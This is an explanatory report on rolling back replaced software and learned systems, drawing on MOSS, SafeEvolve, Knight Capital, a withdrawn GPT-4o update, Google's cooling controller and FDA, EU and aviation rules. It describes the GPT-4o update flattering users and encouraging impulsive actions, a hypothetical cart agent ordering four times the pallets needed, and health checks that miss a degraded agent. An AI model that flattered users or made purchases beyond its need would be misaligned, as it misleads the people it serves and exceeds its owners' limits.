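1. On Monday, version 1 is in service. Its file lists how far to one side the cart should approach each loading bay, in centimetres. The entry for bay 14 is 12.
2. On Tuesday, version 2 takes over. It works in millimetres, so it converts the file, and the entry for bay 14 becomes 120.
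3. By Thursday, version 2 has learned the right approach to three more bays. It has also ordered 40 new pallets at $20 each, although only 10 had broken, and noted the orders in the file.
4. On Friday, the owners discover the mistake and reinstall version 1.

The rollback restores Monday's code exactly. But it leaves the value 120 in place, which version 1 reads as centimetres, so the cart approaches bay 14 from 1.2 metres to the side. The rollback also doesn't cancel the order, so the supplier still delivers 40 pallets and sends a bill for $800.

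The owners could restore Monday's file as well. The cart would then approach bay 14 correctly, but it would lose what it had learned about the other three bays. The file would also not include Thursday's orders, so version 1 would find 10 broken pallets and order replacements again. A better method is to convert the current file back to centimetres.

| What the owners restore | Approach to bay 14 | Knowledge of the three new bays | Pallets on order |
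|---|---|---|---:|
| Code only | 1.2 metres to the side | Kept but misread | 40 |
| Code and Monday's file | Correct | Lost | 50 |
| Code, with the current file converted back | Correct | Kept | 40 |

Somebody has to write and test the reverse conversion, preferably before version 2 goes into service. Some conversions can't be reversed. If version 2 had replaced the separate entries with one average per aisle, no program could recover the originals. The owners can at least keep a version from misreading the file unnoticed by putting a format number at the top and making each version reject any format it doesn't support. The cart would then stop on Friday instead of missing the bay.

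None of the three methods cancels the 30 surplus pallets. The owners have to ask the supplier, who may refuse or charge a fee. Such compensation is a new action, and it rarely restores the original situation. After faulty changes had made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026, Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits. The reset let users use the product more, but it didn't give back the hours they had lost.

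### What to save

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything needed to run a version again. For a language-model agent, this includes the prompts, tools, skills, settings and the exact model, because the same instructions can work differently with another model. In *SafeEvolve*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) developed a safety prompt and a set of safety skills for a 4-billion-parameter model, then gave them to other models. They helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model only slightly on one benchmark and left it almost unable to do ordinary tasks on another. They made an 8-billion-parameter model safer, but it sometimes completed fewer tasks under attack. An old harness may therefore perform differently if its original model is no longer available and it has to run on another.

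The owners also need a record of which changes depend on which. Suppose version 3 of the cart's software adds a route planner that reads offsets in millimetres. Removing version 2's file format would break the planner, although nothing is wrong with the planner itself.

When a fault turns up several replacements after it was introduced, the owners can go back to the last version before the fault, or remove the faulty change and keep the later ones. Going back restores a combination that has already worked in service, but loses every improvement made since. Removing only the faulty change keeps those improvements but produces a combination that nobody has tested. Because changes can interact, the result should have to pass the acceptance rule like any other new candidate.

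Whether a rollback can undo a single change depends on the form of the procedure. If it is written as instructions or code, people can often delete one instruction or function and leave the rest alone. Training mixes the effects of many changes into the same weights, so the owners of a trained procedure usually have to restore all the weights to an earlier version.

### Rollback in *MOSS* and SafeEvolve

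*MOSS* packages the whole agent program as a container image, a file from which a computer can start an identical copy. A separate storage volume holds the user's conversations, memory, login details and settings. When the user approves a new version, a supervising program on the host computer stops the old container and starts one from the new image with the same volume attached.

The supervisor then has 90 seconds to decide whether to keep the new version. Every five seconds, it checks that the container is running, that the agent has sent a "heartbeat" signal in the last 30 seconds, and that two status commands succeed. It commits the new version after three passes in a row, which can be as little as ten seconds after the first pass. Otherwise it restarts the last image known to work. It looks up that image in a separate record, so an outdated request can't send the system into a loop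 of rollbacks.

These checks can catch a program that crashes or hangs, but they don't measure how well it does its job. In the *MOSS* case study, the new code included a gate that blocked a certain way of combining commands. If the gate had also blocked commands the user needed, the version would still have passed, because the heartbeat would have continued. Cai and colleagues, several of whom built *MOSS*, acknowledge that an agent adopted under these safeguards may do worse on tasks it used to complete. The user controls the process with nine commands, none of which restores an earlier version after the checks have passed.

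*MOSS* leaves the user's data in place during both the swap and the rollback. This preserves recent conversations, but if the new version has rewritten a file, the old version might not be able to read it after a rollback. The tests before the swap can't catch this problem because the temporary copies run without the user's data.

SafeEvolve alternates between training an agent's weights and editing its harness, where each edit changes either the safety prompt or the skill collection. For each accepted edit, SafeEvolve saves identifiers for the old and new versions, the failures the edit was meant to fix, and a condition for rolling it back. This is a better dependency record than *MOSS* describes, and it allows a finer rollback. But the published algorithm has no step that checks the condition or reinstates an earlier version, and Mao and colleagues list automated rollback as something future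 systems should have.

| | *MOSS* | SafeEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reinstate | The whole agent program | One edit to the prompt or skills |
| What triggers a rollback | Failed health checks just after a swap | A written condition that no step checks |
| Stored state | Stays as the new version left it | Saved versions of the skills |
| Effects in the world | No procedure for undoing them | No procedure; training takes place in simulation |
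| What the experiments tested | One successful swap | Accepting and rejecting edits |

Neither study reports carrying out a rollback. *MOSS* can install a new version, but there is no published evidence that it can roll back a bad one and leave the user's data in working order.

One of SafeEvolve's experiments shows why a condition isn't enough if nobody checks it. Mao and colleagues trained two models, once with a fixed skill collection and once with one that could change every ten training steps. Each change had to beat the previous version on a set of internal tasks without reducing safety on those tasks. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, Qwen3.5-4B refused 83.83% of requests with the fixed skills and 62.99% with the changing ones. Qwen3-4B refused 71.93% with fixed skills and 6.29% with changing ones, slightly below its 7.39% before the experiment. These were separate training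 runs, so we can't attribute the difference to a particular edit. Reinstating the old skills might not have restored the refusals, because the model weights had also changed.

### How long a fault can stay hidden

A rollback can start only after someone notices the fault, and a small loss takes a long time to notice. Staged release limits the damage in the meantime by giving a new version only a small share of the work at first, but this also slows detection.

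Suppose the warehouse handles 500 jobs a day, and a faulty version completes 77% of them instead of 80%. The table shows how long the owners would need to run both versions side by side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Share of jobs given to the new version | Time to detect the loss | Extra failed jobs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 51 days | 38 |
| 50% | 9 days | 69 |

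The smaller share roughly halves the damage but takes more than five times as long to reveal the fault. If the owners adopt another change every week, seven more will have arrived by the time they detect the fault, and some may depend on the faulty change. Staged release is much better at catching severe faults. A version that failed half its jobs would fail about 12 of its 25 on the first day, compared with about 5 for the old version. With a full release, it would fail 250 that day.

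Staged release also requires two versions to run at once. If the cart's versions 1 and 2 shared one file, each would have to read what the other wrote. *MOSS* avoids staged release because it serves one user from one set of data. Running two versions would mean tying each conversation to one version or moving data between them. Fu and colleagues list keeping shared state consistent across several agents as an open problem.

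Claude Code's quality problems in 2026 show how several overlapping faults can delay detection. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation of one of them. On March 26, the company released a change meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug caused the clearing to repeat at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on April 10. On April 16, it added an instruction to write less, which combined with other prompt changes to reduce coding quality, and it withdrew the instruction four days later.

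These changes and a third one, to how much reasoning the model did by default, affected different users at different times. Anthropic says the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation at first, and that neither its tests nor its own staff's use reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different builds from the public, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic has since promised more gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users.

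### Knight Capital's old code

Rolling back can make a fault worse, even when people notice it within minutes. This happened to Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on August 1, 2012. The failure involved hand-written software rather than a learned procedure. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. One of its functions, called Power Peg, counted the shares already traded and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

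In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on August 1. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight installed it in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. The staging probably gave no warning because no orders for the programme came in until it began.

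On the first morning, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without counting the trades. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. Those servers still had Power Peg too, so the flag now started it on all eight.

In the 45 minutes the fault lasted, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million. The trades also moved share prices, so some other investors paid more and others less than they would have otherwise. Restoring the correct software could not have reversed any of those trades.

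The old router had worked for years and hadn't changed since the week before, but the flag on incoming orders now meant something different, much as "120" did in the cart's file. A version that works with last month's data may fail with today's, so the owners need to test it on today's data.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, before the damage began, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't stop the router. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses even if nobody yet understood the fault, and Knight should have tested the old code before going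 back to it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more usable old version to return to when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

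Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. A longer trial with more users might not have helped, since people often like being agreed with. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

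The release finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began reinstalling the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) quotes an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that free users already had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day.

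The previous version had been in service until a few days earlier, so it still suited the current users, data and computers. That is probably why OpenAI could return to it within a day, so the quick return is little evidence of how well a much older version would have worked. The rollback also removed the whole update, including attempts to make better use of memory and newer data.

Reinstalling the old model changed later answers but couldn't undo what people had already done on the faulty model's advice. The faulty model may also have affected stored state. ChatGPT can store information about its users, and OpenAI found that this memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention checking memories saved while the faulty model was running.

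### Maintaining, rehearsing or deleting the old version

An old version stays usable only if someone keeps testing it, and that costs money. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the owners are to need it and what happens if it fails. Let $p$ be the chance of needing a rollback in a given year and $q$ the chance that the old version works. If it works, it saves an amount $S$. If it doesn't, it causes extra damage $D$. Before maintenance costs, keeping it is worth

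$$p\,[\,qS-(1-q)D\,]$$

per year. Suppose $p$ is 10%, $S$ is \$100,000 and $D$ is \$200,000. An old version with a 95% chance of working is worth \$8,500 a year. If neglect lowers that chance to 60%, the value falls to minus \$2,000, and the owners would do better to delete it. These numbers are invented, and real owners will rarely know $q$ until they try the old version, which is a good reason to rehearse.

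To rehearse a rollback for the cart, its owners would run the old version on a copy of the current data file, with this week's jobs, and then practise returning to the new version. They should repeat the rehearsal whenever they change a file format or a function that the old version uses. Knight did not run such a test in 2005, and the SEC says it could have revealed the fault. Each old version the owners keep adds to the testing work because it needs the same tests.

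Deleting old code from the working machines prevents anything from starting it by accident. The owners can keep a copy in an archive, where a flag on an order can't trigger it, but reinstalling it takes longer and the code may no longer fit the data. Knight had the disadvantages of both choices, because Power Peg could still run but nobody maintained it.

Owners need to keep old versions for at least as long as it takes to detect a fault. If a 3-point loss takes 51 days to show and the owners adopt a new version every week, the last good one may be eight versions back. Su's framework keeps an old learning method "for a time", which would have to be at least 51 days to cover a loss of the same size. Rehearsing a rollback to each of the eight versions would take a lot of work. It would take less work to archive every version with its data and rehearse rollbacks only to the previous version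 and to one old enough to predate a slow fault.

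## How have deployed systems and regulators handled such replacements?

When Google put neural networks in charge of cooling several of its data centres in 2018, it kept its old control rules ready for use. Engineers have since replaced hand-written decisions in compilers and cars with learned ones. Regulators have had to decide which changes to an approved product need a new approval and which the maker can test and install on its own.

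### Google's data-centre cooling

From 2016, a learned system recommended settings for the fans and other cooling equipment, and the data-centre staff decided whether to use them. As Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain, the staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Google then let the system apply its own settings. Every five minutes:

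1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The system discards settings it has little confidence in and any that break the operators' safety limits. It chooses the most efficient of the rest.
4. The data centre's local control system checks the choice against its own limits before carrying it out.

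The old rules no longer choose the settings, but operators can return control to them at any time through a gradual transfer. If the learned controller breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a "neutral state", whereas a Simplex monitor would switch before the limit was broken. Switching afterwards protects the servers only if the operators set the limits well inside the range the equipment can tolerate. Gamble and Gao don't say how large that margin is or how often either fallback took over.

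At launch, the learned controller used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline. Nine months later, the saving was about 30%. Gamble and Gao credit the extra training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. The weather may explain part of the improvement. The 30% figure is a trailing twelve-month average, but the controller had been running only since September, so the average included a winter but no full summer, and each unit of cooling takes less energy in winter. The season would matter less if Google had adjusted the baseline for it.

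Google could have measured the saving more reliably by alternating between the two controllers from day to day, since the old rules still worked. Suppose energy use per unit of cooling varies by about 10% from day to day, and the days are independent. About 100 days, half with each controller, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5% saving, with a 5% risk of a false positive. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later ran live trials at two other sites with Trane, a building-controls company, and in 2022 reported savings of about 9% and 13%. These lower figures are a reason not to expect 30% elsewhere, though they don't contradict the 30%, because the buildings were different.

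Google reported an even higher saving, around 40% of cooling energy, for its earlier system, whose recommendations people had to approve, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind also originally claimed a 15% cut in overhead, the part above 1 in "power usage effectiveness", which is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Data Centre Magazine (January 2026) repeated the 40% figure but described the 15% as an improvement in the whole ratio. That was impossible because the ratio can't fall below 1, and Google's average was already about 1.12 in 2016.

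Gamble and Gao say Google deliberately restricted the autonomous system's operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for more safety. The difference between the 40% and 30% figures doesn't measure the savings lost to this restriction, because the figures come from different periods and possibly different sites.

### Compilers and cars

A compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run. In doing so, it decides whether to copy a function's code into each place that uses it, which is called inlining. Inlining can make the program larger or smaller, depending on the function. LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, made this decision with hand-written rules. In 2021, Google engineers described MLGO, which replaces those rules with a small neural network, and reported that it produced programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's strongest size setting did.

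MLGO replaces only a choice between two valid options. The code that does the copying is unchanged, so a bad network should produce a program that is too large or too slow, but still correct. Engineers can also compile the same programs with both versions and measure the difference, a clean paired comparison that few other replacements offer. MLGO's code is public, so people outside Google can repeat the test.

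Driving software is much harder to compare. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reached customers in 2024. In the release notes, Tesla claimed that one neural network trained on millions of video clips had replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. That figure does not show how Tesla tested the replacement. The fallback was the human driver, who had to supervise the car and take over when necessary. In October 2025, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into the software after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Opening an investigation does not establish that the software is at fault, and this one does not compare the network with the code it replaced.

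Other companies keep a layer of written rules beside the learned driver. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published one set in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

$$d=v_rt+\tfrac12at^2+\frac{(v_r+at)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2B}.$$

This is the same calculation as for the warehouse cart, but with a moving obstacle. The rear car travels at $v_r$, may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $t$, and then brakes at $b$ or harder. The front car travels at $v_f$ and may brake at up to $B$. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, $a=3$, $b=4$ and $B=8$ metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 62 metres, compared with 50 metres under the common two-second rule.

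If the engineers assume that the rear car will brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls to 32 metres. The layer limits any network that drives the car, including later replacements, but the engineers' assumptions determine how often the layer overrides it. The rule doesn't work if the sensors miss the car in front.

| Replacement | What went | What stayed | What is known of the result |
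|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling control | Everyday choice of settings by rules and staff | The old rules as a backup, and two sets of safety limits | Savings of 12%, later about 30%, by Google's account |
| MLGO | Rules for when to inline a function | The code that does the inlining | Programs up to 7% smaller by Google's account, in a test others can repeat |
| Tesla's version 12 | Over 300,000 lines of code, by Tesla's account | A supervising driver | A federal investigation, with no comparison between old and new |

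### Missing comparisons and missing failures

Cases like these can show that a replacement is possible, but they are poor evidence of how often replacements succeed. Companies rarely keep a similar site or group of vehicles on the old software for comparison. They also have little reason to report failed replacements.

Selective publication can make a new controller look effective when it saves nothing. Suppose twenty companies replace their cooling controllers with versions that are no better, and each company's energy use varies by about 10% from year to year for other reasons. On average, the company with the largest drop will see its energy use fall by about 19%. If only that company publishes, readers will see a large saving that the new controller did not cause. Regulators can reduce this problem in their own fields by requiring makers to state the test and the pass mark before they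 have a result.

### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A retrained network could need a new application every few months. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes its future changes in the plan, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the plan together with the device.

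Under U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, the maker can then make any change consistent with the plan without another application. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the changes, so a company can't win approval for a weak product by promising to improve it.

The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current edition is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan should have three parts:

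- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. It also states whether a person or the software itself will install the change, how often changes will come, and whether every device will get the same one.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install it. It includes the acceptance criteria.
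- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The FDA recommends that a plan include only a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. These may include retraining on new data of the same kind, supporting another camera or scanner, or improving performance for a group of patients whose data were scarce before. A plan can also let software install its own updates, but the FDA expects this to be more complicated and suggests setting clear limits on these updates.

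The protocol sets the acceptance rule before the candidate exists. The test data should be independent of the data used to train and choose among models, and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites. A maker usually needs a new application to change the plan, so it can't simply loosen a test that its latest candidate has failed. Wu and colleagues put their evaluator in a protected layer for the same reason.

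If a candidate fails its tests, the maker can leave the old version in service without deviating from the plan. Installing the failed candidate would be a deviation, and would generally make the device illegal to sell. Changing the test can also be a deviation. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, which its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The company therefore needs a new application. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the August 2025 edition of the FDA's guidance also requires that the plan list the change and that the maker carry it out exactly as the protocol specifies.

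Rollback gets much less attention. In an appendix of questions for makers to consider, the FDA asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable". It also asks how the maker will monitor performance after an update and whether users can decline it. A maker could answer these questions in detail and still have an old version that no longer works with current data.

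### A retrained alarm threshold in the United States

Another of the FDA's hypothetical devices is a hospital alarm that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds when the patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity (the share of unstable patients the device detects) stays within a stated margin of the original device's.

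Suppose the network gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds above 0.80. After studying new data, the maker wants to raise this decision threshold to 0.85. There will be fewer false alarms, but the alarm can't detect more unstable patients than before, because every score above 0.85 is also above 0.80. The maker therefore has to show that the alarm won't miss too many of the unstable patients it used to detect.

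A small change to an alarm threshold can require a large clinical test. If the original alarm detects 90% of unstable patients and the margin is 2 percentage points, the new one must detect more than 88%. If the alarm still detects 90% with the new threshold, the maker needs roughly 1,500 recorded cases of instability to have an 80% chance of showing that it meets this requirement, with a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that it does. If the new threshold lowers sensitivity to 89%, which the plan permits, the maker needs over 6,000 cases.

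If the change is in the plan and passes, the maker can install it, update the label, inform users and keep a record without filing a new application. If the plan doesn't mention the threshold, the maker will probably need a new application, because missing an unstable patient could cause serious harm. The maker will also need one if the retrained alarm can predict instability before it begins and the maker wants to advertise this. The FDA's example treats that as a new use, although sensitivity and false alarms haven't changed.

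Comparing each version with the original device guards against bio-creep, and the law applies a similar rule between companies. Many makers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already on the market. If the predicate has a change control plan, the new device must be substantially equivalent to the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. This also gives competitors a fixed version to match. Feng and colleagues point out that companies have sometimes changed products merely to make comparison harder, extend patents or sell a supposedly improved version.

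The baseline for comparison can still change, because once the FDA clears a modified device in a new application, that version can serve as a predicate for later ones. A series of applications could therefore allow some of the gradual decline that a single plan prevents, unless reviewers also look back at the earlier versions.

### The EU's rules on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a modification is substantial if the maker did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning is not substantial if the maker determined it in advance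 and included it in the technical documentation.

The hospital alarm's new threshold would therefore need no new assessment if the maker had planned for it and stayed within the plan. An unplanned threshold would need one only if it affected compliance or the alarm's purpose. It might well affect compliance, because the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the instructions must state. For example, an alarm that detects 87% of unstable patients no longer matches instructions that state 90%. EU medical-device law's own requirements for changes would also apply.

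*Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy) explains that a hospital could take on the maker's legal duties if it raised the threshold without the maker's involvement and the change was substantial. This could affect many owners of adjustable or self-modifying systems. For example, a company that lets an agent rewrite its own decision rules may become responsible for the result, even if it bought the agent from someone else.

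None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that the Council of the EU (2026) adopted on 29 June and that took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The National Law Review lists hiring and credit assessment under stand-alone systems, and medical devices and machinery under products.

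Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The law firm Slaughter and May notes in *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* that this exemption still refers to systems on the market by 2 August 2026, although the duties now start later. On that reading, an alarm first sold in 2027 would not be exempt in 2028, even if its maker never changed it. An older alarm could lose its exemption if a new threshold counts as a significant design change.

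Because the duties haven't started, there is no record yet of how authorities judge a retrained threshold. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through hypothetical cases instead, including a hiring system, a medical device that works with other AI systems, and a general-purpose system that gains the ability to act as an agent. The last is closest to the self-modifying agents described earlier.

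### Frozen models in aviation

Aviation regulators prefer to certify models that have stopped learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train beforehand and then freeze, so the model does not learn during flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI likewise distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service.

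The required level of safety helps to explain this preference. In commercial aviation, the most serious failures must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a one-in-a-billion probability, usually per flight hour. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that standard from testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years to collect them. If the model changed during that time, the earlier hours would no longer be direct evidence about the version in service. Engineers therefore rely heavily on evidence about how they designed and built a system, and freezing the model keeps that evidence tied to a specific version.

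Engineers can still improve a frozen model. Suppose a network warns pilots about obstacles on the runway when its score exceeds 0.80, and new data support a threshold of 0.85. The engineers can retrain the network on the ground, test the new version and freeze it again, but the new version counts as a change to an approved design. Aviation law divides such changes into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major ones. In Europe, an approved design company can approve minor changes itself. Raising the threshold could delay warnings and leave the crew less time to stop, so this change would probably be major and need closer review. Any later change to the threshold would have to go through the process again.

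The AI Act leaves most regulation of such replacements in aviation to the sector's own regulators. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the July amendment also changed Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's main law on civil aviation safety.

Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a near-term way to certify controllers that change more often. Regulators would certify the monitor and the trusted controller instead of each new learned controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the learned controller, and that run-time assurance doesn't suit every system. It would do little for the runway warning or the hospital alarm. A monitor can block a dangerous command, but when an alarm fails to sound there is no command to block, and a monitor that could reliably detect the missed danger would itself be a better alarm.
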